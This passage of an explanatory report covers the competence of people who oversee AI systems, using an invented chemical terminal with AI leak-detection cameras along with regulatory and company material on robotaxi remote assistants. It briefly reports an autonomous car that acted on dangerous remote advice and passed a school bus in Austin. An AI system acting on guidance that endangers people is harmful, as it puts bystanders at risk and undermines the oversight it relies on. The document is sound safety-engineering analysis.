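| Factor | At the invented terminal |
| --- | --- |
| The person's responsibilities | The operator may stop a ship's delivery without asking anyone |
| Supervision | There is none at night |
| Consequences of failure | A fire among the tanks could kill people |
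| Safety integrity level | The cameras and the operator together may not reach even SIL 1 |
| Novelty | Leak detection by machine learning is new to the company and has little accepted good practice |
| Previous experience | Ten years at a control desk help with the valve and the radio, but less with judging a leak score |
| Relevance of qualifications | A certificate in process operations is relevant; one in programming is not |

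The low integrity level suggests a modest standard, while the consequences and the novelty suggest a strict one. IEC provides no formula for combining these factors. Generowicz also notes that IEC does not specify how companies should define or assess competence.

IEC 61511, the process industry's version of the standard, requires people to be competent for the activities "for which they are accountable" (IEC, 2003). A note lists similar factors and adds management and leadership skills. The consultancy Primatech describes a stronger duty, under which a company must address and document the listed items.

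The word "accountable" matters at the terminal because the operations manager is accountable for most of the entries in the allocation table. A company that trained only its operators would not check the manager's competence. Generowicz finds that functional safety courses have been almost entirely for technical staff, although the underlying problems in major accidents tend to be managerial or organisational.

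### HSE's cycle for managing competence

*Managing competence for safety-related systems* (2007) sets out a method for managing competence across the whole organisation, with 15 principles in four phases. Britain's safety regulator, HSE, issued it with the IET and the British Computer Society. Companies do not have to follow it, but those that do will normally be doing enough to comply with British law.

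In the planning phase, the company lists all the work that affects functional safety, including work in emergencies, and asks what could happen if somebody did it badly. In the design phase, it sets criteria for each role and decides how to assess people against them. In the operation phase, it recruits, assesses and develops people, assigns work to them, and responds when somebody performs badly. In the last phase, it audits and reviews the arrangements and changes them where necessary.

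HSE makes this a cycle because competence can decline without the person noticing. Beginners do not know what they cannot do. Training reveals the gaps and then closes them, and with practice the work becomes almost automatic. Bad habits or a change in technology can then leave people unaware of their limits again. For example, an operator who learned to read the terminal's alarms under one model version might keep applying the same rules of thumb to the next.

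For the planning phase, HSE recommends that companies consider new measures that would reduce their dependence on competence. Before the terminal raises the competence standard for operators, it should therefore check whether a better valve or another detector could do part of their work.

HSE also expects people to recognise their own limits and be willing to point them out. The company should assign people only work it has assessed them as competent to do, and should empower them to refuse anything else. If someone falls slightly short, closer supervision may be enough for now. At the terminal, an operator who has not yet passed the night tests could work the day shift.

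HSE tells its inspectors to look for a structured process that links training to the site's major-accident hazards and to its safety-sensitive roles and tasks. A site could show this with a record that connects the leak hazard to the alarm task, and the alarm task to the test results, but not with a folder of course certificates.

### What AI adds

HSE's guide is almost 20 years old and does not cover machine learning. Adelard lists six areas of competence for nuclear operators who use AI, taken mostly from existing literature. Digital literacy is the general ability to use modern technology and deal with its problems. Computational literacy covers basic concepts such as algorithms and how hardware and software interact. AI and data literacy means knowing how AI systems work and fail, and being able to judge data quality. The other three are linguistic literacy, ethical literacy, and knowledge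 of the plant and the task.

These areas are too broad to test directly, and the terminal's operator does not need all of them equally. Data literacy gives a useful criterion, which is that the operator must know that a leak score of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance of a leak. Linguistic literacy concerns ambiguity in language, so it matters only if the company buys a language-model adviser. Computational literacy is hard to connect to anything the operator does, although the technician who restores old model versions needs some. Ethical literacy, which includes accountability and fairness, seems more important for the manager, who decides whether someone should walk beside a flammable liquid in fog.

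Adelard recommends further research to define the competences, behaviours and mindset that operators need, so it does not treat the list as settled. Until that research exists, a company can use the list to look for gaps in its own requirements, but would be unwise to cite it to justify a requirement.

### Must operators be able to do the task without the AI?

Adelard's most demanding claim is that operators need to be able to perform the task themselves "in a sense", either manually or with conventional tools, if they are to understand an AI system's output and eventually take ownership of it.

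The argument for requiring operators to be able to do the task themselves is fairly strong. They can compare the system's output with their own judgement, and carry on when the system fails. But wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment, so ability at the task is only a partial defence against automation bias.

At the terminal, the claim holds for judging a single camera picture, which an operator can do and should be able to do with the score hidden. It fails for monitoring, because an operator cannot watch every picture for a whole shift. The operator can still find leaks by conventional means, using the second worker and a gas detector.

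Some AI systems do what no person can do. Adelard sees the greatest potential benefits in functions that neither people nor conventional software can practicably perform, such as predicting failures from very large data sets. If operators had to be able to perform these functions themselves, nobody could be competent to supervise the systems. Adelard concedes that failures are likely to be harder to detect when neither operators nor conventional monitors can judge the output.

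In an invented example, a model analyses 200 signals and predicts that a pump bearing will fail within three weeks. No engineer could reach that conclusion from the same signals, but an engineer can stop the pump, run the plant without it and inspect the bearing. The company can therefore require engineers to check the prediction by other means and to keep the plant safe without the model.

This works when the model gives a warning, but not when it misses a failing bearing, because nothing prompts an engineer to inspect it. The company still needs routine inspections or a separate vibration alarm. If an output takes effect before anyone can check it, even a competent operator cannot stop an error, so the system needs fixed limits on its outputs. Adelard warns that these limits may remove some of the benefit of using AI.

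Adelard's claim is therefore too strong as a general rule. A better requirement is that operators can judge any output they must accept or reject, and can bring the system to a safe state without the AI. If they cannot judge an output, the company should not describe their approval of it as a safeguard.

### Profiles for four roles

The same five steps give different results for different roles. The company might write these profiles for the terminal.

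| Role and task | Required performance | Knowledge and skills | Level | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Responsible person: decides when to rely on the cameras | Relies on them only in conditions with enough evidence, and stops when a stop rule applies | Can read trial results condition by condition; knows the supplier's limits and the company's legal duties | Decides alone, subject to the safety adviser's veto | Decisions on sample supplier files, some with evidence missing |
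| Operator: responds to alarms and listed anomalies | Responds correctly to at least 90% of leak alarms within 3 minutes 45 seconds | Can judge a camera picture, knows when the cameras are unreliable, can start the fallback | Works alone at night | Unannounced tests and drills |
| Maintainer: looks after the cameras and installs updates | Returns no camera to use with the wrong view, threshold or model version | Can align a camera, stage a leak the same way each time and restore an old version | Works alone on cameras, but needs the manager's approval for a new model | Finds faults that a colleague has planted |
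| Independent assessor: checks the safety argument | Finds errors that would change the decision | Understands functional safety, tests of machine learning and human performance | Senior, and outside the project | Earlier assessments, and a review of a sample safety case with planted errors |

The responsible person has to know what would make a test result misleading, but does not need to know how to build a model. In one sample file, the supplier could claim that the system finds 96% of leaks when nearly all the test videos were filmed by day. A manager who accepts that figure for night unloading would fail the assessment. Havtil's *Follow-up of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025), a letter from Norway's offshore safety regulator to the companies it oversees, reports that auditors often meet decision makers with limited knowledge of AI regulation. The manager's competence profile should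 therefore cover legal duties as well as statistics.

The operator also needs to know something about the other safeguards. Havtil requires personnel to know which barriers exist, what each is for and what performance the company expects of it. At the terminal, an operator who wrongly believes the system can close the valve by itself may wait for it to do so.

The maintainer may work for the supplier or another contractor. HSE lets a company include contractors in its own competence system or rely on the contractors' systems, but the company must have enough evidence that the people who do the work are competent. The terminal could ask the contractor's technician to pass the same planted-fault test as its own technicians.

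IEC 61511 requires the assessment team to include at least one senior competent person who was not on the project's design team. The ISA Working Group's *Competency Framework for Independent Safety Assessors (ISAs)* (2013) is a starting point for the independent assessor's competence criteria, but a company using it for AI should add its own criteria for data and model testing. One person may not have all the necessary knowledge. HSE allows for this by asking companies to set requirements for the team as a whole, so a safety engineer and a data scientist could do the assessment together.

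The AI can have a profile too. IET suggests there may be a case for setting criteria for an AI assistant, such as accuracy and precision, and testing it regularly if a person would have to pass a competence test to do the same work. The terminal already does something similar with its monthly staged leaks.

### How good the terminal's operator has to be

The company has to justify the 90% figure in the operator's profile. It can do this by working back from the risk. All the figures here are invented.

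Suppose leaks large enough to need a shutdown happen 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years. The company's target is no more than 0.001 uncontrolled releases a year, or one in a thousand years. To meet that target, the safeguards must fail on at most 1% of these leaks.

The cameras miss 5% of leaks, and the operator fails to respond correctly to 10% of the alarms for the rest:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.145

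Together they fail to stop 14.5% of leaks, which gives 0.0145 uncontrolled releases a year. This is more than 14 times the target.

Stricter competence requirements and more training cannot bring the rate below 0.005 releases a year. The cameras miss 5% of leaks, and even a perfect operator would receive no alarm for these.

A better camera system would not make the operator's task realistic either. The 600 daytime trials support a miss rate of at most 0.5%. Even with that miss rate, the operator could fail on only about 0.5% of alarms, and the company would need nearly 600 correct responses in a row to demonstrate that level of reliability.

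The company therefore follows HSE's advice and reduces its dependence on competence. It installs an automatic shutdown with its own gas detectors and its own valve, which acts when two detectors agree and fails on 5% of leaks. An uncontrolled release now requires both the automatic shutdown and the combination of cameras and operator to fail:

0.1 × 0.145 × 0.05 = 0.000725

| Arrangement | Leaks not stopped | Uncontrolled releases a year |
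| --- | --- | --- |
| Cameras, and an operator who fails on 10% of alarms | 14.5% | 0.0145 |
| Cameras, and a perfect operator | 5% | 0.005 |
| Automatic shutdown alone | 5% | 0.005 |
| Cameras, an operator who fails on 10% of alarms, and automatic shutdown | 0.725% | 0.000725 |
| Target | 1% | 0.001 |

The company can now find the worst operator performance that still meets the target. If x is the share of alarms on which the operator fails:

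0.1 × 0.05 × (0.05 + 0.95x) ≤ 0.001

This gives x ≤ 0.158, so the operator can fail on at most about 16% of alarms. A standard of 90% success meets the target with some margin. Twenty-nine correct responses in a row show with 95% confidence that the success rate is at least 90%, by the same calculation as for the camera trials.

With this calculation, the manager can explain to operators why the standard is 90% and work out what would change it. If leaks needing a shutdown turned out to happen twice as often, the operator could fail on only about 5% of alarms, and the company would need 59 correct responses in a row.

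### What the calculation assumes

The calculation treats the automatic shutdown as independent of the cameras and the operator. If a power cut or another common cause disabled everything during more than about one leak in 360, the terminal would miss its target. Sharing a valve would be worse, because a valve that fails to close on 1% of demands would by itself use up the whole 0.001. The company should also not count a shutdown that needs alarms from both the gas detectors and the cameras, because that shutdown cannot act on a leak the cameras miss.

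Under Havtil's rules for Norwegian petroleum facilities, AI that forms part of a safety barrier must meet the same requirements for reliability and independence as any other technology. Where fire and gas detection or emergency shutdown must work independently of other systems, that requirement still applies when AI is added.

Operators who know that an automatic shutdown exists may wait for it instead of closing the valve themselves, especially if someone has been reprimanded for closing it before. This can create a dependence that wiring diagrams do not show, so the tests should take place with the shutdown installed and the operators aware of it.

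The drills also have to resemble a real leak. If operators who achieve 90% in tests manage only 80% during a real leak, the result is 0.0012 releases a year and the terminal misses its target. Tests on a quiet afternoon would be a poor measure of how an operator performs at 4 a.m. while answering the radio. To count as correct, a response has to include the whole task, so an operator who acknowledges the alarm without closing the valve has failed.

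For simplicity, the company has assumed that every leak happens in conditions where it relies on the cameras. Unloading at night or in fog depends on the second worker and needs a separate calculation. The company has also ignored leaks that the operator notices without an alarm, which makes the result slightly pessimistic.

The company has to decide whether the 29 successes must come from one operator or from the group. Pooled results are enough to estimate the site's risk if leaks are equally likely on every shift, but they can hide a weak operator. Suppose three operators never fail and a fourth fails on one alarm in five. The group succeeds 95% of the time, and the fourth operator has about a 21% chance of passing seven tests in a row. With one test a week shared among four people, the group could complete 29 tests in about seven months, while each individual would need more than two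 years. The company could get individual results sooner by testing operators on recorded scenes in a training room, though they will probably be more alert there.

A strict test also fails some competent operators. An operator who succeeds on 95% of alarms has only about a 23% chance of producing 29 successes in a row. The company could decide beforehand to allow one mistake, which raises the number of test alarms to 46. Either way, an operator who fails the test has not yet demonstrated the standard but may still meet it.

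### Limits on credit for human response

Even with excellent test results, the company could claim only limited reliability for its operators. Process-safety engineers often use layer-of-protection analysis, which multiplies the failure probabilities of independent safeguards, as the terminal has just done. They customarily assume that a trained operator fails on at least one alarm in ten, however well operators do in drills. A few dozen drills cannot reproduce the confusion of a real emergency, and a mistake in the procedure could make every operator fail in the same way.

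Similarly, IEC 61511 does not allow a company to claim that an ordinary control system reduces risk by a factor of ten or more unless the system meets the standard's requirements for safety systems. This also limits what the company can claim for an operator whose alarm comes through that control system.

The terminal stays within both limits. The company assumes that the operator fails on 10% of alarms, and it needs only a fivefold reduction in risk from the cameras and the operator together. If the company had relied on an operator who fails once in 200 alarms, an experienced assessor would have rejected the argument without looking at the drill results.

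Time is a harder problem, because many engineers give no credit for a human response unless the operator has at least ten minutes, and solvent at the terminal reaches the river in six. An assessor who applied that rule would count only the automatic shutdown, which leaves 0.005 releases a year. The company could then buy a shutdown system that fails on no more than 1% of leaks, which would just meet the target without an operator. Or it could build a kerb along the pipeline to hold the solvent back for 15 minutes. Either might cost less than years of drills, and the kerb would also help when the operator is slow.

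### Other ways to justify a standard

Companies can justify competence more easily by pointing to a qualification. Generowicz, who holds a functional safety qualification himself, compared the main ones in 2013 and asked which best measured competence. He answered "none of them". An exam can test whether candidates understand the standards and can calculate a failure probability, but it cannot practicably test whether they can lead a team, inspect software or judge how a change affects safety. The International Society of Automation said that its own certificates recognised only education.

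HSE accepts certificates as evidence that can reduce the effort of an assessment but not replace it. It advises companies to ask whether the exam came straight after the training, because such an exam may test only short-term memory. One of the courses Generowicz describes typically lasted three days, with the exam on the fourth. Such a certificate would be useful evidence about the terminal's assessor, who needs to know the standards, but almost no evidence of how the night operator responds to an alarm.

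Hours or years of experience are also easy to count. The certification body TÜV Rheinland required three years of functional safety experience for its engineer certificate and ten for its expert certificate. Another programme took three years off its experience requirement for candidates with an engineering degree, although a degree may not teach what three years of practice would. Experience is good evidence of competence when it includes the situations that matter. Adelard notes that an operator's ability to sense that something is wrong depends greatly on experience. But an operator at the terminal would meet a real leak alarm about once in 42 years, so 5,000 hours without one are mainly evidence that the operator can handle routine work. The Uber driver in Tempe had supervised the car on the same route 73 times before the crash.

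A company can also argue that its operators already hold a licence for similar work. The more similar the work, the stronger the argument. According to HSE, the ability to connect wires according to a diagram transfers easily between jobs, but someone competent to write software for a vehicle's engine may not know how a computer-controlled suspension can fail, so is not yet fully competent to write software for that. Likewise, a driving licence shows that a person can drive, but not that they can watch a car drive itself for an hour and still react in time.

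It is better to judge equivalence one criterion at a time. A control-room operator from a refinery could probably skip the terminal's tests on valves and radio procedure and take only those on camera pictures and leak scores. The company would then have to check whether the refinery's operators worked alone and how much time they had to respond.

The risk calculation suits only tasks that the company can stage many times. The operations manager may decide on a new model version three times a year, so nobody can collect 29 such decisions in a reasonable period, and nobody can say exactly what share of them must be right. For that role the company has to rely more on sample files, relevant experience and qualifications, and on a safety adviser who is able and willing to use the veto.

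## Training, assessing and keeping operators competent

The company at the invented terminal wants its night operators to respond correctly to at least 90% of leak alarms within 3 minutes 45 seconds. It has to train new operators to that standard and needs a way to notice when experienced ones fall below it.

### A training programme, in order

Training starts with how the system works and fails. An hour is probably enough to explain how the model learned from example videos, because operators will never train one. They should spend much longer on recordings from the site, including leaks the system detected, steam that triggered false alarms and leaks it missed, each shown with its leak score.

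The trainee next learns the operating domain, both at a desk and outdoors. The trainee walks the pipeline with the list of permitted conditions and then carries out the start-of-shift check. Before one of these checks, when no ship is unloading, the trainer moves a camera slightly or loads an old model version, and the trainee has to find the change.

The trainee then practises in a training room on recorded scenes, some with planted faults. These might include a frozen picture, thickening fog, a system left in test mode, or a flow mismatch with no leak alarm. Most scenes should contain no fault, or the trainee will learn to report one every time. The company should keep some scenes back for the assessment.

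In takeover drills, trainees practise the whole task at once. The alarm sounds while the trainee is on the radio, and the response is timed until the trainee presses the valve button. Some drills should begin without an alarm, for example with a call from the ship about a smell of solvent. In others, the trainer switches off the cameras during an unloading, with the second worker already on the pipeline, and the trainee has to start the fallback.

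The trainee then works real shifts beside an experienced operator. This supervised duty is good practice for routine work, but it can teach the trainee to dismiss alarms. An operator answers about 15 alarms a month, almost certainly all false, so a trainee practises dismissing about 30 in two months of supervised duty. The weekly recorded leaks should continue during this period so that the trainee also practises on alarms that need a response.

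The last step is for somebody other than the trainer to sign the operator off. The sign-off should name the task and the system version, for instance "may answer leak alarms alone, day and night, with model version 4.2 and an alarm threshold of 0.60". A certificate with only the words "trained on the leak detection system" would still look valid after the supplier replaced the model.

### When to assess people again

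The company could set these triggers for reassessment. The intervals are invented.

| Trigger | What may have changed | Reassessment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New model version or alarm threshold | Operators' rules of thumb about which alarms are steam | Ten recorded scenes, scored by the new version, before it goes into use |
| Six weeks away from the control room | Memory of the fallback, and judgement of pictures | Ten scenes, one takeover drill and one shift with a colleague |
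| An accident, near miss or failed test | Unknown until somebody investigates | New scenes based on the event, for every operator |
| A year without any of these | Slow decline | The full assessment |

Updating the AI model can make a good operator perform worse. Suppose the old model raised an alarm whenever a camera showed steam drifting past one of the pumps, and operators learned to dismiss that camera's alarms at a glance. If the new model ignores steam, an alarm from the same camera is much more likely to be a leak, and operators who still dismiss it at a glance could miss one.

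In a 1998 meta-analysis of skill decay, Arthur, Bennett and colleagues found that people who went without practice lost more skill on cognitive tasks than on physical ones, and more on tasks that demand accuracy than on tasks that demand speed. An operator who returns after a long illness may therefore reach the button as quickly as before but misjudge the situation, and a drill that measured only response time would not detect this.

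A ten-scene test can detect a large decline but not a small one. If the company allows one mistake, an operator who still succeeds on 90% of alarms has about a 74% chance of passing, and one who has dropped to 70% has about a 15% chance. An operator who fails should therefore take a longer test before the company draws conclusions.

### Whether seeing failures in training helps

Training with planted faults is based on the idea that people who have seen a system fail will check it more carefully. Experiments support this, but the benefit is narrower than trainers might expect.

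In an experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), 24 people ran a simulated process plant with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. During training, some experienced a few wrong diagnoses, while the others were only told that these could occur. Those who had experienced the failures later checked more of the information needed to verify the aid's advice. The experiment was too small to show reliably whether the extra checking prevented mistakes.

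The kind of automation failure that operators experience in training seems to matter. Sauer, Chavaillaz and Wastell (2016) trained 45 people for three and a half hours on a similar simulation. For one group the automation worked perfectly, for another it sometimes misdiagnosed faults, and for a third it sometimes failed to detect them. A week later everyone faced both kinds of failure. The people who had trained with missed faults were very prone to accept a wrong diagnosis, so experience of one kind of failure had not protected them against the other. Any differences in trust that the training had created disappeared during the test.

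Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000) tested a different kind of training, which taught people about automation bias and the errors it causes. The training made them less likely to follow a wrong instruction from the automation, but no better at noticing events that the automation had failed to report. Working in pairs did not help either.

That last result matters most for the terminal, where the worst failure is a leak with no alarm. Training can probably make operators more careful about what appears on the screen. The evidence that it can help them notice what the system misses is much weaker, so the terminal has to rely on the gas detectors and flow mismatch alarm for that. The company should also include in training every kind of failure it expects operators to handle, because practice on frozen pictures may not improve how they judge a misleading score.

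All three experiments used simulations, and none followed people for months. The clinicians in the knee-scan study had seen wrong AI diagnoses beforehand, yet the AI still sometimes misled them, so showing operators failures only once, at the start, is a weak defence. The terminal's weekly recorded leaks repeat the experience, and that repetition may be why a similar method has lasted in airport security.

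### California's rules for remote staff

Few regulators have written detailed rules on training people who supervise or assist an AI system. California has done so for self-driving vehicles. Its rules differ for remote drivers, who steer, brake or accelerate the vehicle, and remote assistants, who only give it advice or a new goal.

The adopted text for vehicle testing, in California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, sets these requirements:

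| | Remote driver | Remote assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State permit for the individual | Yes | No |
| Driving licence | Valid, and held for the previous three years | Valid |
| Driving record | No more than one violation point, no at-fault crash that hurt or killed someone, no drink- or drug-driving conviction in ten years | No requirement |
| Fatigue | The company must describe how it assesses and reduces it | No requirement |
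| Training | General training and assessment, then certification for each type of task | General training and assessment, then certification for each type of request |

The training rules are almost identical, and both cover the driving system, the tools and the procedure for passing a problem to someone else. The company must keep a list of the requests each assistant can handle, and may send each request only to someone certified to handle it. This resembles the terminal's sign-off for a named task. But the sections on remote staff set no training length, pass mark or retest date. They also don't tie certification to a software version, although the company must tell the DMV within ten business days if it materially changes the training.

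An earlier draft required an individual permit for assistants too. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains why the department dropped this requirement. Commenters had argued that the permit exists to give the department more oversight of people's driving records, and assistants do not drive. The department added that assistants may frequently join or leave a company, so individual permits would burden the industry unnecessarily. SFMTA, San Francisco's transport agency, had supported permits for both roles.

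The first reason is sound, since a clean driving record is only weak evidence that someone can interpret a camera picture, but it does not justify less outside scrutiny of the assistant's job. In Austin, one wrong word from an assistant led a car to pass a school bus. Turnover is also an argument for scrutiny, because a workforce that changes often contains more beginners. A better rule might leave out the individual permit and have the department inspect test results for a sample of assistants.

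The DMV confirmed to a legislative committee that a valid licence can come from another country, according to the California State Assembly, so companies can run remote operations for California from abroad.

California also limits remote drivers of heavy trucks to 11 hours of driving within a 14-hour period on duty. Remote drivers of lighter vehicles have no such limit, although conventional taxi drivers do.

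### What seven companies told a senator

No federal standard in the United States covers remote assistants. In February 2026 Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, sent 14 questions to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. His office published the findings in March in a report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

All seven companies refused to disclose how often their remote assistants intervene. Without that figure, outsiders cannot tell whether there are enough assistants or how rushed they are. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) puts about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. Two invented request rates show why the figure matters. If every vehicle were running and each request took 30 seconds of an agent's time, one request per vehicle per hour would occupy 25 agents. Four an hour would require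 100, and cars would have to wait.

The companies gave various reasons. Aurora wrote that the frequency varies and that it is confident in its procedures (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). May Mobility called the figures confidential and argued that they change quickly, that companies measure them differently, and that they could mislead. Nuro warned that publishing operational details could create security risks or reveal proprietary information.

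May Mobility has a point about comparing rates, because a low rate could mean that a car copes well or that it fails to request help when it should. That is a reason to publish the rate with a definition and an explanation. Motional's reply comes closest to doing this. In 2022, about 90% of its remote sessions concerned unusual stationary obstacles, and the share has since fallen to about 6%. The company did not give the total number of sessions, so these figures show how the type of work has changed but not how busy its agents are.

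The companies also differ in how long a message takes to travel between the vehicle and the assistant, and in how they train and employ people.

| Company | One-way delay, in milliseconds | Staff and training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aurora | Not disclosed | Coursework, shadowing and assisted practice; 12-hour shifts |
| May Mobility | 100–140 on average; 500 at worst | Simulator, then private roads, then public roads; a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked |
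| Motional | 300 to the agent, 80 back | About 60 days of training, with supervisors on site |
| Nuro | 200 | US licence, clean driving record and regular drug tests |
| Tesla | Not disclosed | Staff can also drive the car remotely at up to 10 mph |
| Waymo | 150 within the US, 250 from abroad | Background checks, drug tests, and tests of colour vision and spatial recognition |
| Zoox | 333 at worst | Says the car would not act on outdated guidance that presents a safety risk |

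The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but knows of no research or federal standard on how much delay would make remote assistance dangerous. A car at 45 mph travels about 5 metres in 250 milliseconds. That matters a great deal to someone steering the car, but for someone advising a stationary car, it matters much less than the seconds they need to understand the picture. Delay is a larger concern for Tesla, whose staff can drive the car remotely. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that Waymo told the senator it has never used remote driving on the road, and that a function for moving a stopped car forward at 2 mph has been used only in training.

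The finding that attracted most attention was where Waymo's agents work. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that roughly half are in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. Agents in the Philippines must have a Philippine driving licence, but not an American one. No other company in the inquiry uses agents abroad. The senator's office argues that a foreign licence cannot replace an American one because traffic rules differ.

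This concern is reasonable, but an American licence is not enough either. The agent who gave the wrong answer about the Austin school bus was in Michigan, so distance from the United States cannot explain the mistake. The senator's office asks whether that agent had an American licence or a slow connection. Waymo could give every agent the same test on recorded scenes, which would reveal more about their competence than the country that issued their licence.

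All the companies said their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but the Austin car did not. A company should therefore not use this assurance as a reason to train its assistants less. Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate.

The replies also include some good practice. May Mobility searches its records for sessions that an agent could have handled better, turns each into a simulation and discusses it with the agent. Other staff can then practise on a real mistake. Aurora lets its staff report fatigue without punishment, which is useful, although its 12-hour shifts make fatigue more likely. These are the companies' own descriptions, and none of them published results showing that the training works.

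### Ships and aircraft

The international training convention for shipping, STCW, was written for seafarers who serve on board, so it may not cover somebody who controls a ship from an office. The IMO's new code for autonomous ships therefore lets each flag state's administration draw on STCW when it sets requirements for the staff of remote operations centres.

STCW is a sensible place to start because it links each competence to the knowledge required, how a candidate must demonstrate it and the criteria for judging the result. A navigator ashore still has to know the collision rules. But a seafarer's certificate does not show that its holder can manage a delayed video feed, switch between several ships, or notice trouble without feeling the deck move. Flag states also have discretion, so two of them could set different standards for operators doing the same job in the same room.

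DNV, which classifies ships, tried to fill part of this gap in 2021 with a competence standard for remote control centre operators, DNV-ST-0324. A companion document, DNV-RP-0323, describes a scheme for certifying these operators. A shipowner could use the standard to add the remote part of the job to a seafarer's existing qualifications. The standard is private, so it binds a company only if a flag state, a customer or the company itself adopts it.

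The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is still working on its rules for AI. In November 2025 it published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, for detailed guidance on trustworthy AI, and took comments until February 2026. The proposal covers machine learning that assists people or works with them in a team, and deals with human factors as well as technical assurance.

EASA's 2024 concept paper, on which this work builds, says that the organisation applying for approval should identify the new skills users will need and close any gaps. It should also assess whether users may lose existing skills, and use training to reduce that risk. This second expectation is unusual, and it is useful because it makes the applicant think about loss of skill before the system arrives. At the terminal, the manager could ask which current tasks operators and patrols will stop doing before buying the cameras.

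### Losing skill through using AI

The best-known evidence that AI can erode skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to highlight possible adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Doctors then used the AI for some examinations and not for others, depending on the date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

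Before they began using AI regularly, doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, when working without AI, they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4%). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers suggested that regular use of AI had made the doctors less attentive when they worked without it.

There are other possible explanations. The study did not compare these centres with similar ones that had no AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have contributed. Critics pointed out that the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 before AI to 1,382 afterwards, including those done without it, so doctors may have been busier. Detection with AI was 25.3%, also lower than before the system arrived. Either the AI made up for only part of the lost skill, or something else, such as workload or a different mix of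 patients, reduced detection in both groups. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill, but their habits could have changed in that time.

The study is therefore a good reason to check for loss of skill, but weak evidence of how much to expect. A more convincing study would compare centres with and without AI over the same months and record each doctor's workload. In the meantime, a company can test its own operators working without the AI, first before it installs the system and then every few months afterwards.

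Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact, even though many had practised little. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots who normally followed what the automation was doing more closely seemed to retain these mental skills better.

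Practice at the terminal should therefore concentrate on judgement, because operators are unlikely to forget how to press a button. Once a month, the company could run an unloading without the cameras and with the second worker on the pipeline. The operator would have to follow the flow readings, decide where to send the second worker and judge radio reports. Between these sessions, operators could judge recorded pictures with the score hidden.

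Practising manual control does little to improve operators' ability to judge when the system is wrong. This is a separate skill, which they can practise only with the system switched on.

### Signs that competence is slipping

Between assessments, the company can watch four measures. Each can mislead.

| Measure | Possible sign of trouble | How it misleads | A useful check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
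| Planted faults caught | More misses | Operators may recognise the recordings, or be more alert when they expect a test | Use new scenes and random times |
| Override rate: how often the operator rejects the system's output | A sudden rise or fall | The system may have changed, and a high or low rate can be correct | Count right and wrong overrides separately |
| Response time | Slower responses | A fast response may be a reflex, and a slow one may be a careful check | Compare times only for correct responses |
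| Hours outside the operating domain | More hours of reliance on the cameras at night or in fog | Bad weather raises the figure, and poor records lower it | Take the hours from the light sensor and the visibility board, not from memory |

The override rate at the terminal is almost useless unless the company separates correct overrides from incorrect ones. Nearly every alarm is false, so an excellent operator and one who has stopped looking both dismiss nearly all of them. Only their responses to the planted leaks distinguish them. In a system that is usually right, such as the knee-scan AI, a very low override rate could mean either that the advice is good or that operators accept it blindly.

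A company should never reward agents for speed without checking their answers. An agent who replied "No" to every question about school buses would have excellent response times but would get some answers wrong. Response time is still a tempting measure because software records it automatically, and companies can use it to see whether cars are waiting too long. Motional, for example, evaluates its agents partly by how long they take to connect to a vehicle and resolve its request.

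Planted faults give the most direct evidence, but results accumulate slowly. With one test a week, the terminal has 13 results a quarter for all its operators together. The company could investigate whenever a quarter has three or more misses. If the group still succeeds on 90% of alarms, chance alone would trigger an investigation in about 13% of quarters. If the group had dropped to 80%, the rule would detect the decline in only about half of quarters. Running more tests would help, as would combining results from several quarters.

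The number of hours operators rely on the system outside its operating domain depends partly on their manager. If operators relied on the cameras through six foggy nights because the second worker was never available, more training would not solve the problem. The company should also avoid punishing people for bad figures, because operators who expect a reprimand will find ways to improve the figures, such as warning each other about tests.

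When one operator's results fall, the company can move that operator to the day shift, with a colleague in the room, while it finds out why. When everyone's results fall in the same week, the cause is more likely to be something they share, such as a new model version, a changed screen or an extra duty. Retraining four people would then take weeks without fixing the cause.
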